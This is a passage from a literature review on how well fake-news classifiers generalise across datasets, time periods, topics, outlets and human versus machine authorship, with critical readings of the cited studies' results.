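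Verma found that removing the news agency's name from ISOT's datelines lowered F1 by half a point. A classifier can therefore do without the name, but one trained with it may still depend on it. To find out, researchers have to change the suspected feature and see whether the trained classifier's predictions change.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this for several features, using seven detectors and 16 datasets. Fourteen of the datasets already existed. The researchers built the other two by turning question-and-answer pairs into true statements, then changing the answers to make false ones.

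One set of experiments left the texts unchanged and varied which ones were used for training. Every item was labelled for sentiment, writing style, topic or perplexity (how predictable its wording is to a language model). Training items were then chosen so that, for instance, most fake ones were negative and most real ones positive, and the pairing was reversed in the test set. The control was a random training sample of the same size. With sentiment reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 85% to 35% on Twitter15, but only from 90% to 85% on PolitiFact articles. In a few cases accuracy rose, such as when topic was reversed on one of the new datasets.

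In the other set, Wan and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rewrite the texts in a particular style, such as formal or informal, and again reversed the pairings between training and testing. Human judges found that 91% of the rewritten texts kept their original truth or falsehood. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

| Detector | Original texts | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
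|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

An accuracy of 7% is much worse than guessing. BERT and DeBERTa had learned to label the texts by tone or word choice, so they got nearly all of them wrong when the pairing of style and label was reversed. The prompted models were not trained on the pairing and could not learn it, but their accuracy was not far above guessing to begin with. When Wan and colleagues asked for texts in the style of a young or an old writer, accuracy barely changed. Human judges could hardly tell which age or gender the model had been asked to imitate, so there was little for a classifier to learn.

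These experiments show that trained classifiers will rely on an easy shortcut if the data contain one. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary training data contain one, because Wan and colleagues arranged the correlations themselves. In PHEME, one of the datasets they used, fake and real items had similar sentiment, style, topic and perplexity before any rearranging. In ISOT, publisher style separates the classes far more sharply.

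A dataset can pass an audit and still be of little use for training. Of the 45 datasets that Thibault and colleagues assessed, only FA-KES passed all three of their checks, which covered giveaway words, giveaway dates and claims that are impossible to assess. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues compared methods on FA-KES, none scored above 0.56, and fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.47. FA-KES has only 804 articles and its labels are partly automated, so it may be too small or too noisy to learn from, or the wording of its articles may give little indication of whether they are true.

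## Tests across datasets

A test on a collection that somebody else built is harsher than Verma's test on new subjects within ISOT. Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019) ran one of the first systematic tests of this kind in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, using four English fake-news corpora. They trained classifiers on the wording and style of one corpus, then tested them on held-out texts from that corpus and on the other three. Performance was about 20% worse on the other corpora. The most important features also differed between corpora.

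A classifier that starts at 90% accuracy and loses a fifth of it is still well above guessing. Most later tests found bigger drops.

### Same topic, same period

Differences in topic and date are obvious possible causes of failure on a new dataset, since political training data may lack the vocabulary of celebrity gossip. Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, tried to remove both differences. They chose four datasets of political news, mostly from around the 2016 US election, and avoided satire and clickbait. Two of the datasets came from Kaggle, a website for sharing data and running machine-learning competitions. They combined five ways of turning text into numbers with six learning algorithms and averaged the results.

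| Training dataset | Articles | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake or Real" | 6,060 | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 20,800 | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (part) | 422 | 54% | 54% |

All four datasets are about half fake, so 52% is close to tossing a coin. Matching the topic and the period was not enough.

The 36% is odd, because a classifier that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%. Hoy and Koulouri listed the words that pushed a classifier towards each label. In the competition data, "Hillary", "October", "2016" and "FBI" counted towards real, while in "Fake or Real" they counted towards fake. The words that counted towards fake in the competition data included "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which look like traces of the *New York Times*. Hoy and Koulouri suggest that the conflicting keywords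 may explain the large drop. A simpler explanation is that the two labels were swapped in their copy of the competition data. In that case the 36% should be 64%, and the other rows may be wrong too, because they include tests on the competition data.

Swapped labels would also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Some of the classifiers used 34 linguistic measures, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns, instead of the words themselves. These classifiers lost less accuracy on the competition data, which Hoy and Koulouri took as a sign that style carries over better than vocabulary. With swapped labels, a score nearer 50% could mean that style carried over less.

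They also suggest that the datasets were too small to train classifiers that generalize. But in their own results, the classifiers trained on 422 articles did as well on other datasets, on average, as those trained on 44,898.

### Older methods and newer ones

*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) reports that older, simpler methods work better on new datasets than fine-tuned neural networks do. The study trained six of each on five datasets, using only headlines or single statements. BERT and related models scored highest on every dataset when the test items came from the same dataset as the training items. On other datasets, most of their F1 scores were close to 0.50. Two boosting methods, which add up the votes of many small decision trees, mostly scored above 0.50.

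AdaBoost was simple enough to inspect because it used only 50 trees, each of which checked a single word. After training on ISOT, LIAR or the Kaggle competition data, it reached an F1 of at least 0.748 on FakeNewsNet and on a set of COVID-19 news. But only 12% to 26% of the titles in those two datasets contained any of the 50 words. AdaBoost must therefore have given most titles the same label, which the paper infers was "true".

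In FakeNewsNet, 75% of the titles are true, as are 66% of those in the COVID-19 dataset. If the paper computes F1 for the true class, as the reported scores suggest, labelling every title true would give 0.86 on FakeNewsNet and 0.80 on the COVID-19 dataset. AdaBoost's scores are therefore weak evidence that it learned anything about fake news that applies to other datasets.

In a larger comparison, Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained each method on one dataset and tested it on nine others. The older methods had median F1 scores of 0.51 or 0.52, and DeBERTa's was 0.535, but none of the differences among the trained classifiers was statistically significant.

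### Twitter and Reddit

Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Deception Detection*, tested classifiers across platforms instead of across published datasets. They used a list of news outlets rated trustworthy or deceptive and collected two sets of texts from 2016, retweets of the outlets' own Twitter accounts and Reddit comments on posts that linked to the outlets' websites. They trained one neural network on each platform and a third on both.

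| Training data | Test data | Trustworthy items labelled trustworthy | Deceptive items labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter | 46% | 81% |
| Twitter | Reddit | 89% | 10% |
| Reddit | Reddit | 62% | 49% |
| Reddit | Twitter | 87% | 11% |
| Both | Twitter | 60% | 80% |
| Both | Reddit | 59% | 72% |

On the unfamiliar platform, each network called about nine in ten items trustworthy, whether they were or not. Overall accuracy would hide the extent of this failure because it depends on the share of trustworthy items in the sample. The Reddit-trained network would have scored about 87% on a Twitter sample that was almost all trustworthy, and 11% on one that was all deceptive.

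Training on both platforms gave better results on Reddit than training on Reddit alone, though the combined training set was also twice as large. The Reddit labels are doubtful, because a comment takes the label of the outlet that somebody else linked to. A comment mocking a conspiracy site is therefore labeled deceptive. The network trained on Reddit was only a little better than guessing even on Reddit, so it had learned little that could transfer to the other platform.

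Glenski and colleagues sorted 7,316 tweets in English, French, German, Russian and Spanish into clickbait, conspiracy and propaganda. They report worse performance on languages other than English, though training on several languages may narrow the gap. They compared a classifier trained on all five languages with classifiers each trained and tested on a single language, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a classifier handles a language it wasn't trained on.

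### Ten datasets and twelve methods

Dell'Oglio and colleagues made the widest comparison, using ten datasets. Besides ISOT, LIAR-PLUS, FA-KES (which they call Fakes) and the PolitiFact articles, they used Celebrity (gossip), Infodemic (social-media posts about COVID-19), Cidii (articles and posts on Islamic issues), NDF (articles and posts about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame), and Horne and FakeVsSatire (both political articles). They ran four tests on each method. The first was in-domain and the second cross-dataset. For the third, they trained on 2,000 texts (100 fake and 100 real from each dataset) and tested on the rest. The fourth was leave-one-dataset-out.

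| Method | Same dataset | One dataset, tested on the others | Small sample of all ten | All datasets but the test one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.77 | 0.545 |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

These are median scores. The networks trained from scratch scored 0.50 or just above in the second test. MERMAID, a method designed for unfamiliar domains, scored 0.645 in the fourth, and some prompted language models scored higher.

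The preprint's table for the fourth test prints the same row for logistic regression and BERT, and nearly the same row for three other methods. The supplement's precision and recall figures for each class show that the shared row belongs to BERT. The 0.53 given above for logistic regression is therefore calculated from the supplement, where its accuracy ranges from 0.50 to 0.59 across the ten datasets.

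A few labelled texts from the new domain helped DeBERTa far more than a large archive from elsewhere. In the third test, it trained on about 70,000 texts from the other nine datasets and scored 0.44 on Cidii. In the fourth, it trained on only 2,000 texts, 200 of them from Cidii, and scored 0.94.

The third test also provides evidence about λ, the combined error of the best single classifier for two domains. A single DeBERTa network scored at least 0.78 on eight of the ten datasets, so one classifier can fit most of these labelling rules even though they differ. But the network may identify which dataset a text comes from and apply a separate rule to each, so the result doesn't show that the datasets share a common sign of fakeness.

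The next table compares DeBERTa's leave-one-dataset-out scores with its in-domain scores. The paper reports them as F1 scores, but they match the accuracies implied by the figures in the supplement, so the fair baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other nine | Always the more common label | Fake items labelled fake | Real items labelled real |
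|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 75% | 91% |
| Horne | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 64% | 80% |
| PolitiFact | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 48% | 79% |
| Celebrity | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 82% | 48% |
| Infodemic | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 85% | 37% |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 93% | 13% |
| Fakes | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 67% | 37% |
| NDF | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 94% | 17% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 96% | 5% |
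| Cidii | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 98% | 5% |

As the last two columns show, DeBERTa called almost everything in Cidii, LIAR-PLUS and NDF fake. Its MCC works out at around 0.08 on Cidii, against 0.67 on ISOT. DeBERTa may have learned to treat anything that doesn't read like a news agency as fake, because ISOT dominated the training mix. When ISOT was the test set, and so absent from training, DeBERTa recognised 91% of its real articles. Dell'Oglio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

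A classifier that labels every item fake may still score fake items higher than real ones, in which case moving the cut-off would fix the problem. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this as the chance that a random fake item scores higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Verma found AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 for the three ISOT-trained classifiers on LIAR, so no cut-off would help them much there.

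#### Hard datasets

Low cross-dataset scores are weak evidence of domain shift if the classifier could not do the task in the first place. This applies to Fakes, where DeBERTa did worse than always answering "real" in both tests, and to LIAR-PLUS, which was hard for every trained method even in-domain.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues examined some of DeBERTa's in-domain mistakes. On Fakes, it classified as real some invented reports from the Syrian war that named real towns and cited official-sounding sources. On LIAR-PLUS, it classified a true statement that cancer costs over $20 billion a year as fake with 99.5% confidence, and they suspect that it had learned to treat statistics as a sign of fake news. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples suggest possible causes but don't show how common each one is.

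Borderline statements explain some of the difficulty of LIAR. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* drops the statements rated "half-true" or "barely true". On the remaining statements, DeBERTa's accuracy was 67.5% and the best method's was 69.7%, still a modest gain over the 56% from always answering "true".

#### Leaving out satire

Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test without FakeVsSatire and Horne, the two datasets that label satire as real. DeBERTa's score rose from 0.44 to 0.57 on Cidii, fell from 0.65 to 0.56 on Celebrity, and changed by no more than 0.04 on the other six datasets. Trained classifiers still did badly on most of the datasets.

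The paper also reports that logistic regression lost 21 points on ISOT and gained 15 on NDF without satire, but those figures compare it with BERT's scores. Compared with logistic regression's own scores in the supplement, the changes are about one and three points, respectively.

The two satire datasets make up about 800 of some 70,000 training texts. If removing 1% of the training data can move a score by 13 points, small differences between methods in this test may be noise.

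### Larger and more varied training data

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, tested whether a much larger training set helps. They fine-tuned BERT on each of three common datasets and on 408,000 articles from the 2019 edition of NELA, where each article is labeled with its publisher's rating. The scores are macro F1.

| Training data | Kaggle competition | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
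|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The classifier trained on ISOT did worst on other datasets. On the Kaggle articles, it had an accuracy of 54.8% and a macro F1 of 0.354, exactly the scores it would get by giving every article the same label. Its accuracy on FakeNewsNet was 28.5%. Three quarters of those articles are real, so it must have labeled most of the real ones fake.

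When trained on Kaggle and tested on ISOT instead, BERT scored 0.816. D and λ are the same in both directions, so the difference between the two scores probably comes from what BERT learned from each dataset.

Training on NELA gave the best scores on each of the other three datasets, except that models trained on FakeNewsNet or ISOT did better on their own dataset. Adding NELA to the training data of the other three raised scores on unfamiliar datasets by 27 points on average and lowered in-domain scores by 0.7. This fits the case for mixing sources, but NELA is both larger and more varied than the others, and Kishi and colleagues did not separate the effects of size and variety. Size alone can't be enough, because ISOT, the largest of the other three, transferred worst to other datasets.

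The result also counts against the idea that edited news is bad training data. Like ISOT, NELA consists of news articles, but they come from many outlets in each class. The score of 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, where fact-checkers judged individual stories, is a better measure of how well NELA's labels work for detecting false stories than the very high score on ISOT, which also labels articles by publisher.

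The Kaggle column is hard to trust. Hoy and Koulouri reached about 90% accuracy on that dataset, and *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* reports about 96% for BERT. Kishi and colleagues scored 0.631 and attribute this to the official division into training and test articles, which they think reduces leakage. The official test labels could also be unreliable, since nothing they tried scored above 0.71 on those articles.

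NELA's advantage faded within a year. The classifier trained on the 2019 edition scored 0.787 on held-out articles from 2019 and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, although both editions used the same labelling policy. Kishi and colleagues attribute the drop to the passage of time or a change in the outlets covered. It could also have come from the rise in the share of fake articles, from 22% to 52%, or the growth in the number of outlets in the full collection, from 261 to 519.

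### Which difference causes the drop

The change from one NELA edition to the next is small compared with the shift in most of these tests, where topic, genre, source, period and labelling rules all change at once.

Treating a dataset as one domain can also hide differences within it. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) report that a change of topic can affect results even within a single dataset, depending on how they split it.

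Dell'Oglio and colleagues tried to isolate some of the factors by grouping their datasets. One grouping separated the six datasets of only news articles from the four with shorter or mixed texts. They conclude that a change of genre is an independent and substantial cause of failure, and that training on articles carries over to short texts better than training on short texts carries over to articles.

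Their figures offer little support for this. The table's caption describes the columns as training datasets, but the discussion treats them as test datasets, and the direction of the supposed asymmetry depends on which is right. On either reading, DeBERTa averages 0.55 where the genres match and 0.53 where they differ.

If the caption is right, the same table and a similar one for topics show how well each dataset works as training data. DeBERTa averaged about 0.46 on the other datasets after training on Infodemic's social-media posts and 0.47 after training on ISOT's articles, so avoiding newswire did not help by itself. The best training sets were NDF and Celebrity, at a little over 0.6, although each has fewer than 600 texts.

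They also blame differences in labelling, noting that DeBERTa scored at most 0.57 on LIAR-PLUS after training on datasets with simpler fake-or-real labels. This can explain only a small part of the low score, because DeBERTa reached just 0.63 when it trained on LIAR-PLUS itself.

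## Tests that change one factor at a time

A cross-dataset test changes many things at once, so a researcher cannot tell which change lowered the score. A single very large collection allows a finer test if every article has a date, a topic and a named outlet, and if the same raters judged all the outlets. A researcher can then hold back every article with some property, such as a publication date after 2019, train a classifier on the rest, and test it on the held-back articles. The genre and the labelling rule stay the same.

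The researcher also sets aside a random sample of the familiar articles and tests the same trained classifier on both sets. The gap between the two scores shows how much performance drops after the change, but it rarely reflects that change alone. If the researcher holds back all right-leaning outlets, for example, the test articles differ from the training articles in outlet as well as political leaning. Those outlets may also publish a different share of unreliable articles, which affects the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

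### The misinfo-general benchmark

Verhoeven and colleagues turned their 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers into a benchmark of this kind, called misinfo-general. The articles come from the NELA collections and date from 2017 to 2022. Each article's label is based on its publisher's Media Bias/Fact Check rating. They masked publishers' names in the text so that a classifier could not use them to identify who had published an article.

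Their classifier is DeBERTa-v3, with most of the network frozen at its pretrained values and only a small part trained. Freezing reduces the compute needed to retrain the network for every split, and it limits how much the network can memorise particular articles. The table gives the classifier's MCC on familiar and unfamiliar articles for each factor.

| What is new in the unfamiliar articles | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Change |
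|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The classifier is mediocre even on familiar articles. If half the articles were unreliable and the classifier made as many mistakes on one half as on the other, an MCC of 0.46 would mean it got 73% right. The RoBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues trained on a random split of NELA got 97% right. Masking and freezing probably explain part of the difference, since both make it harder to recognise an outlet.

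Every change except the pandemic lowered the score, but only removing right-leaning outlets cut it by more than half. Some cross-dataset results were much worse. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained DeBERTa on nine datasets and tested it on Cidii, its MCC was about 0.08. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap fits the idea that near-chance scores usually occur only when several things change at once, probably including what the label means.

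These results also bear on the argument about canonical data, because the classifier lost accuracy even though the benchmark contains only news articles. The benchmark does not vary genre, so it cannot show whether moving from news to tweets or forum posts would reduce accuracy more.

The large drop on right-leaning outlets has at least two possible causes. American collections tend to contain more right-leaning than left-leaning unreliable sites. If that also holds for these 488 publishers, holding out the right-leaning ones removes many of the unreliable examples from training, and the classifier has to recognise a kind of outlet that was rare in its training data. The other possible cause is a change in class balance.

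"Questionable" is Media Bias/Fact Check's category for outlets with extreme bias, propaganda or poor sourcing. A classifier trained without these outlets is still trained on other unreliable ones, including conspiracy sites and satire. Its score of 0.23 on questionable outlets suggests that these categories share only part of a recognisable style. A moderation tool would have the same problem if a new type of disreputable site appeared.

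### Why an unseen event did no harm

The classifier did slightly better on COVID-19 articles than on familiar ones. This is surprising because the pandemic brought its own vocabulary and false claims, and earlier researchers had found that misinformation classifiers do worse on events missing from their training data.

The most likely explanation is that the pandemic was a new subject covered largely by the same outlets as earlier news. A site that writes in a certain way about elections probably writes in much the same way about vaccines, so a classifier that relies on those habits can work without using the subject.

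The result doesn't show that the classifier could judge claims about the virus, because the labels describe outlets. Flagging a disreputable site's article on infection figures counts as correct even if the figures are accurate. The gain of 0.03 is also small enough that a different share of unreliable articles in the pandemic set could explain it.

### New topics and new outlets

An earlier experiment found the same contrast between subject and publisher. Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, collected 103,219 web pages from 223 sites. PolitiFact had listed 205 of the sites as fake-news or impostor websites, and the other 18 were news outlets that Americans trusted more than they distrusted in a Pew Research Center survey. The two groups supplied roughly equal numbers of pages, so always guessing the more common label would be about 51% accurate.

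Przybyła divided the pages into five parts in three different ways, and for each division tested on every part in turn after training on the other four. The first division was random. The second kept all the pages on a topic in the same part, after a statistical model had sorted the pages into 100 topics by the words they contained. The third kept all the pages from a site in the same part.

| Classifier | Random | New topics | New sites |
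|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |
| Style measures | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Network averaging over sentences | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |

Every classifier's score fell by about one point or less on new topics. On new sites, BERT's score fell by 20 points and the word-count classifier's by 28. BERT's drop is close to the one Zhou and colleagues found on NELA, from 96.9% to 80.4%, although the two studies used different articles and raters.

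The topic test is fairly mild. The 100 topics overlap, and two of the largest compare Donald Trump with his predecessor or his election rival, so a new topic may closely resemble one in the training data. A good result on this test is not evidence that a classifier trained on politics would work on celebrity gossip.

Przybyła designed the last two classifiers in the table so that they would not memorise sites. The style classifier uses sentence length, capital letters, sequences of parts of speech, and counts of words in broad categories, but no individual words. The sentence network scores each sentence separately and averages the scores, which makes it less likely to rely on one giveaway phrase. This network had the lowest accuracy on the random split and the highest on new sites, so in-domain accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier would do best on new sites.

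Even the style classifier lost almost 12 points on new sites. Przybyła suggests that it may have learned the styles of individual sites, or picked up standard page elements, such as invitations to share a story, that survived the conversion to plain text. The accuracy on new sites also depends on very few trusted outlets, since the 18 outlets were split into five parts, an average of fewer than four per part.

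### Time

Fake-news sites are often short-lived. Fewer than a quarter of the sites on PolitiFact's 2017 list were still active in 2019. After two years, a classifier will therefore be used on articles from many new publishers, and a drop in performance that looks like an effect of time may be an effect of the new publishers.

In *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) tested how a classifier performed over time while keeping the outlets the same. They took 158,500 articles on American politics from the 2018 edition of NELA, published by 48 outlets between February and November. Sixteen outlets were mainstream, 16 unreliable and 16 heavily biased. The classifier, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), used 196 measures of each article's text and title, mostly of style, complexity and emotion, plus one for whether the outlet had a Wikipedia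 page. They trained it on the first two weeks and tested it on every later week.

Over 38 weeks, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for telling unreliable from mainstream outlets, and from 0.87 to 0.83 for telling biased from mainstream outlets. Horne and colleagues had expected a faster decline. With style measures alone, the AUC for unreliable outlets fell from 0.94 to 0.74, so the slower decline depended on combining several kinds of measure. Weekly retraining on newly published articles reduced the loss.

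They then repeated the experiment fifty times, each time leaving ten randomly chosen outlets out of training. In the training period, the average AUC for distinguishing unreliable from mainstream news was 0.86 on the left-out outlets, compared with 0.94 on familiar ones. Switching to new outlets therefore lowered AUC immediately by about as much as 38 weeks did with familiar ones. Results varied widely across the repetitions, from about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. This variation may come partly from lopsided draws, such as nine unreliable outlets and one mainstream one, and partly from real differences between outlets.

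Horne and colleagues made the classifier's task easier by choosing outlets from the extremes. The mainstream ones scored above 90 in ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. Outlets in the middle would be harder to classify.

The larger loss that Kishi and colleagues found between two editions of NELA may be partly due to new outlets. Verma found almost no loss over time in ISOT, where house styles were probably stable. These results suggest that time alone moderately reduces performance, and that the loss is greater when new publishers appear.

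### Scandals, small sites and right-leaning sites

Overall scores do not show whose articles a classifier gets wrong. In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) examined this for five published classifiers, the only ones of the 23 they reviewed for which they could get working code. Three use only article text, one combines text with data on who shares what, and one uses only the sharing data.

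Bozarth and Budak ran the classifiers on 231,600 articles from 1,390 sites that Twitter users had shared around the 2016 US election campaign. They also ran the text-only classifiers on articles from the 2018 edition of NELA. Media Bias/Fact Check supplied the labels for both datasets. Before training, they deleted 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites. A classifier based on word and word-pair counts still fell from an AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA to 0.72 on sites absent from training. They suggest that other writing habits still identify the outlet, such as the *New York Times* custom of calling the president "Mr."

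A classifier that used only measures of style and psychology generalized better. On the election articles, its AUC was 0.80 on a random split, 0.73 on new sites and 0.82 on articles published after the training period.

#### After a scandal

Bozarth and Budak also tested the classifiers on sudden events. For each scandal of the autumn campaign, including Trump's *Access Hollywood* tape and Hillary Clinton's pneumonia, they trained on articles from before the event and tested on articles from the next three, five or seven days. They did the same for scheduled events, such as debates, and for ten random dates.

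Error rates after the scandals were about the same as after the random dates for four of the five classifiers. The fifth, which used only sharing data, wrongly flagged credible articles 10 percentage points more often after the scandals. Users may have changed what they shared, while the language of the articles stayed much the same. This agrees with the COVID-19 result on misinfo-general, although the events and classifiers were quite different.

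An article's subject mattered more than its timing. The text-only classifiers wrongly flagged credible articles about scandals more often than credible articles about policy or the election race. Credible reports on a candidate's sex life or health may share vocabulary with disreputable sites. A classifier can therefore perform as well on new scandals as on old ones and still be unreliable on both.

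#### Which credible sites get flagged

On sites absent from training, four of the five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from small credible sites more often than those from large ones. Two also wrongly flagged articles from credible sites no more than three years old more often than those from older ones. Random splits tend to hide such errors because they put articles from most of the test sites in the training set.

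All five classifiers flagged credible articles from right-leaning sites more often than those from left-leaning ones. The gap was 40 percentage points for the sharing-based classifier, which had the best F1 of the five (0.42), and 10 points for the classifier based on style and psychology (F1 of 0.39). The 10-point gap was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Przybyła's style classifier erred in the same direction, rating Fox News and TheBlaze the least credible of the trusted outlets.

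Bozarth and Budak offer two explanations. Few left-leaning fake-news sites were available for training, so a classifier may learn to treat right-leaning language as a sign of unreliability. Or some of the "credible" right-leaning outlets may have repeated false stories, so some of the flags would be correct and the labels wrong. The first explanation would also help account for the drop on misinfo-general when right-leaning outlets were missing from training. Publishers of small or conservative news sites would have good reason to object if a platform used such a classifier without checking its flags.

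### The objection to outlet labels

All of these experiments label articles by outlet, so a critic can say that they measure how well a classifier recognises outlets, and that a drop on new outlets shows only that those outlets weren't in the training data. The best support for this objection comes from Zhou and colleagues, who shuffled the labels among outlets and found that RoBERTa still reached 95%.

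Verhoeven and colleagues consider it enough that articles from reliable publishers tend to be more accurate. Their classifier also seems to have learned more than the identities of individual outlets. If it had only memorised them, its MCC on new outlets should have been near 0, but in their benchmark it scored 0.37, compared with 0.48 on familiar outlets.

This rules out memorising individual outlets, but the classifier may still recognise a type of outlet. It may have learned what amateur political websites look like, which would carry over to other such sites whether or not a given article is true. *The Times Mexico*, a site on PolitiFact's list, mixed invented stories with articles copied from reputable publishers such as Yahoo Finance. Przybyła's style classifier rated it one of the two most credible disreputable sites. That was an error according to the outlet's label, but it may have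 been correct for the copied articles.

The same difficulty affects one of Bozarth and Budak's findings. Four of their five classifiers more often classified articles from fake-news sites as credible when the articles were about the election race. Bozarth and Budak note that such sites may generally report on the election accurately, so the classifiers could have been right about articles labeled fake.

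These tests are therefore good evidence about tools for finding disreputable outlets, but weaker evidence about tools for finding false stories. Horne and colleagues defend the first aim, arguing that articles from extremely unreliable sources can be detected robustly without finer labels. Outlet labels are also easy enough to collect for constant retraining, while fact-checked articles are not.

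### A change of author

Most articles in these collections predate the wide use of large language models. News sites now use them for honest work as well as fabrication, so whether a machine wrote an article and whether the article is false are separate questions. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of human readers, criticises experiments with only a "real or fake" question for mixing up the two questions, since a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

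Classifiers can also mistake machine-written text for fake news. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten BERT-type networks on celebrity news from GossipCop. Humans wrote all the real articles and half the fake ones, and ChatGPT wrote the other fakes. The networks caught about 98% or more of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. They also did much worse on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased than on the originals, often classifying the paraphrases as fake.

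The training data explain this well, because every machine-written article in them was labeled fake, just as articles with a Reuters dateline are labeled real in ISOT. The gap narrowed when the researchers added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles to the training data.

*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) systematically varied the mix of human-written and machine-written articles in the training data. ChatGPT's fakes were based on the human-written ones, so the author changed while the subjects stayed much the same. RoBERTa trained only on human-written articles, real and fake, could separate true from false machine-written articles almost as well as human-written ones. But when all the fakes in training were machine-written and all the real articles were human-written, it classified most human-written fakes as real.

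The worst result came from a training set in which machines had written all the real articles and humans all the fakes. The network caught 4% of the machine-written fakes. After the researchers replaced a third of the human-written fakes in training with machine-written ones, it caught 98%. The network had been classifying articles by whether a human or a machine wrote them, and it stopped when authorship no longer separated the real articles from the fakes.

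This is some of the clearest evidence that old, human-written training data are not in themselves the problem. Classifiers trained on such data performed nearly as well on ChatGPT's articles, and the failures came from training sets in which real and fake articles had different kinds of author. However, the evidence comes from one dataset and one early model. *Can Humans Tell?* notes that detectors of machine-written text get worse as the models that write it improve, so classifiers that rely on the same traces may behave differently with newer models.

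Tests on headlines have given less encouraging results. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* used Grover, a text generator from 2019, to write new headlines for fake articles in ISOT and in a COVID-19 dataset. Six BERT-type networks that had been at least 98% accurate on ISOT's original headlines caught only 47% to 60% of the new ones. ISOT's fake headlines share strong patterns, such as frequent use of the word "video", which a new headline for the same article may lack.

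Some older methods did better, but not consistently. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word frequencies, correctly identified 83% of the new headlines for ISOT and 14% of those for the COVID-19 set. High scores here are weak evidence of skill because every item in these test sets is fake, so a classifier that labels almost everything fake would score well.

More recent results are mixed. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which methods built for human-written fakes did significantly worse on machine-written ones. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found smaller drops in performance. They had three language models paraphrase both the real and the fake items in two datasets, so that authorship would not reveal the label, and compared 17 detectors on the original and paraphrased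 versions.

On COVID-19 news, all 17 detectors did best on the human-written items, but none lost more than seven points of F1 on the paraphrases. BERT scored 0.93 on the originals and between 0.88 and 0.92 on the paraphrases. These losses would be less informative if the detectors had also trained on paraphrased text. On LIAR, which grades truth on six levels, F1 was mostly between 0.20 and 0.26 for both original and paraphrased statements, and some detectors scored higher on the paraphrases. Random guessing among six labels would give about 0.17, so the detectors had little accuracy to lose.

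## Experiments with elicited lies

A publisher's rating or a fact-checker's verdict can show that a text is unreliable or false, but not that its author was lying. Annotators can't reliably tell either, because people tend to believe what they read and are poor at spotting lies. Deception researchers therefore usually ask participants to write some texts sincerely and others insincerely. Each label then comes from the writer, the only person who knows whether the text is sincere.

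Lies elicited in experiments are less realistic than lies told outside them. Participants lie with permission, often to nobody in particular, and lose nothing if a reader detects the lie. Many spend only a few minutes on the task for a small payment. The instructions can also affect how participants write, and a classifier may learn those effects instead of signs of lying.

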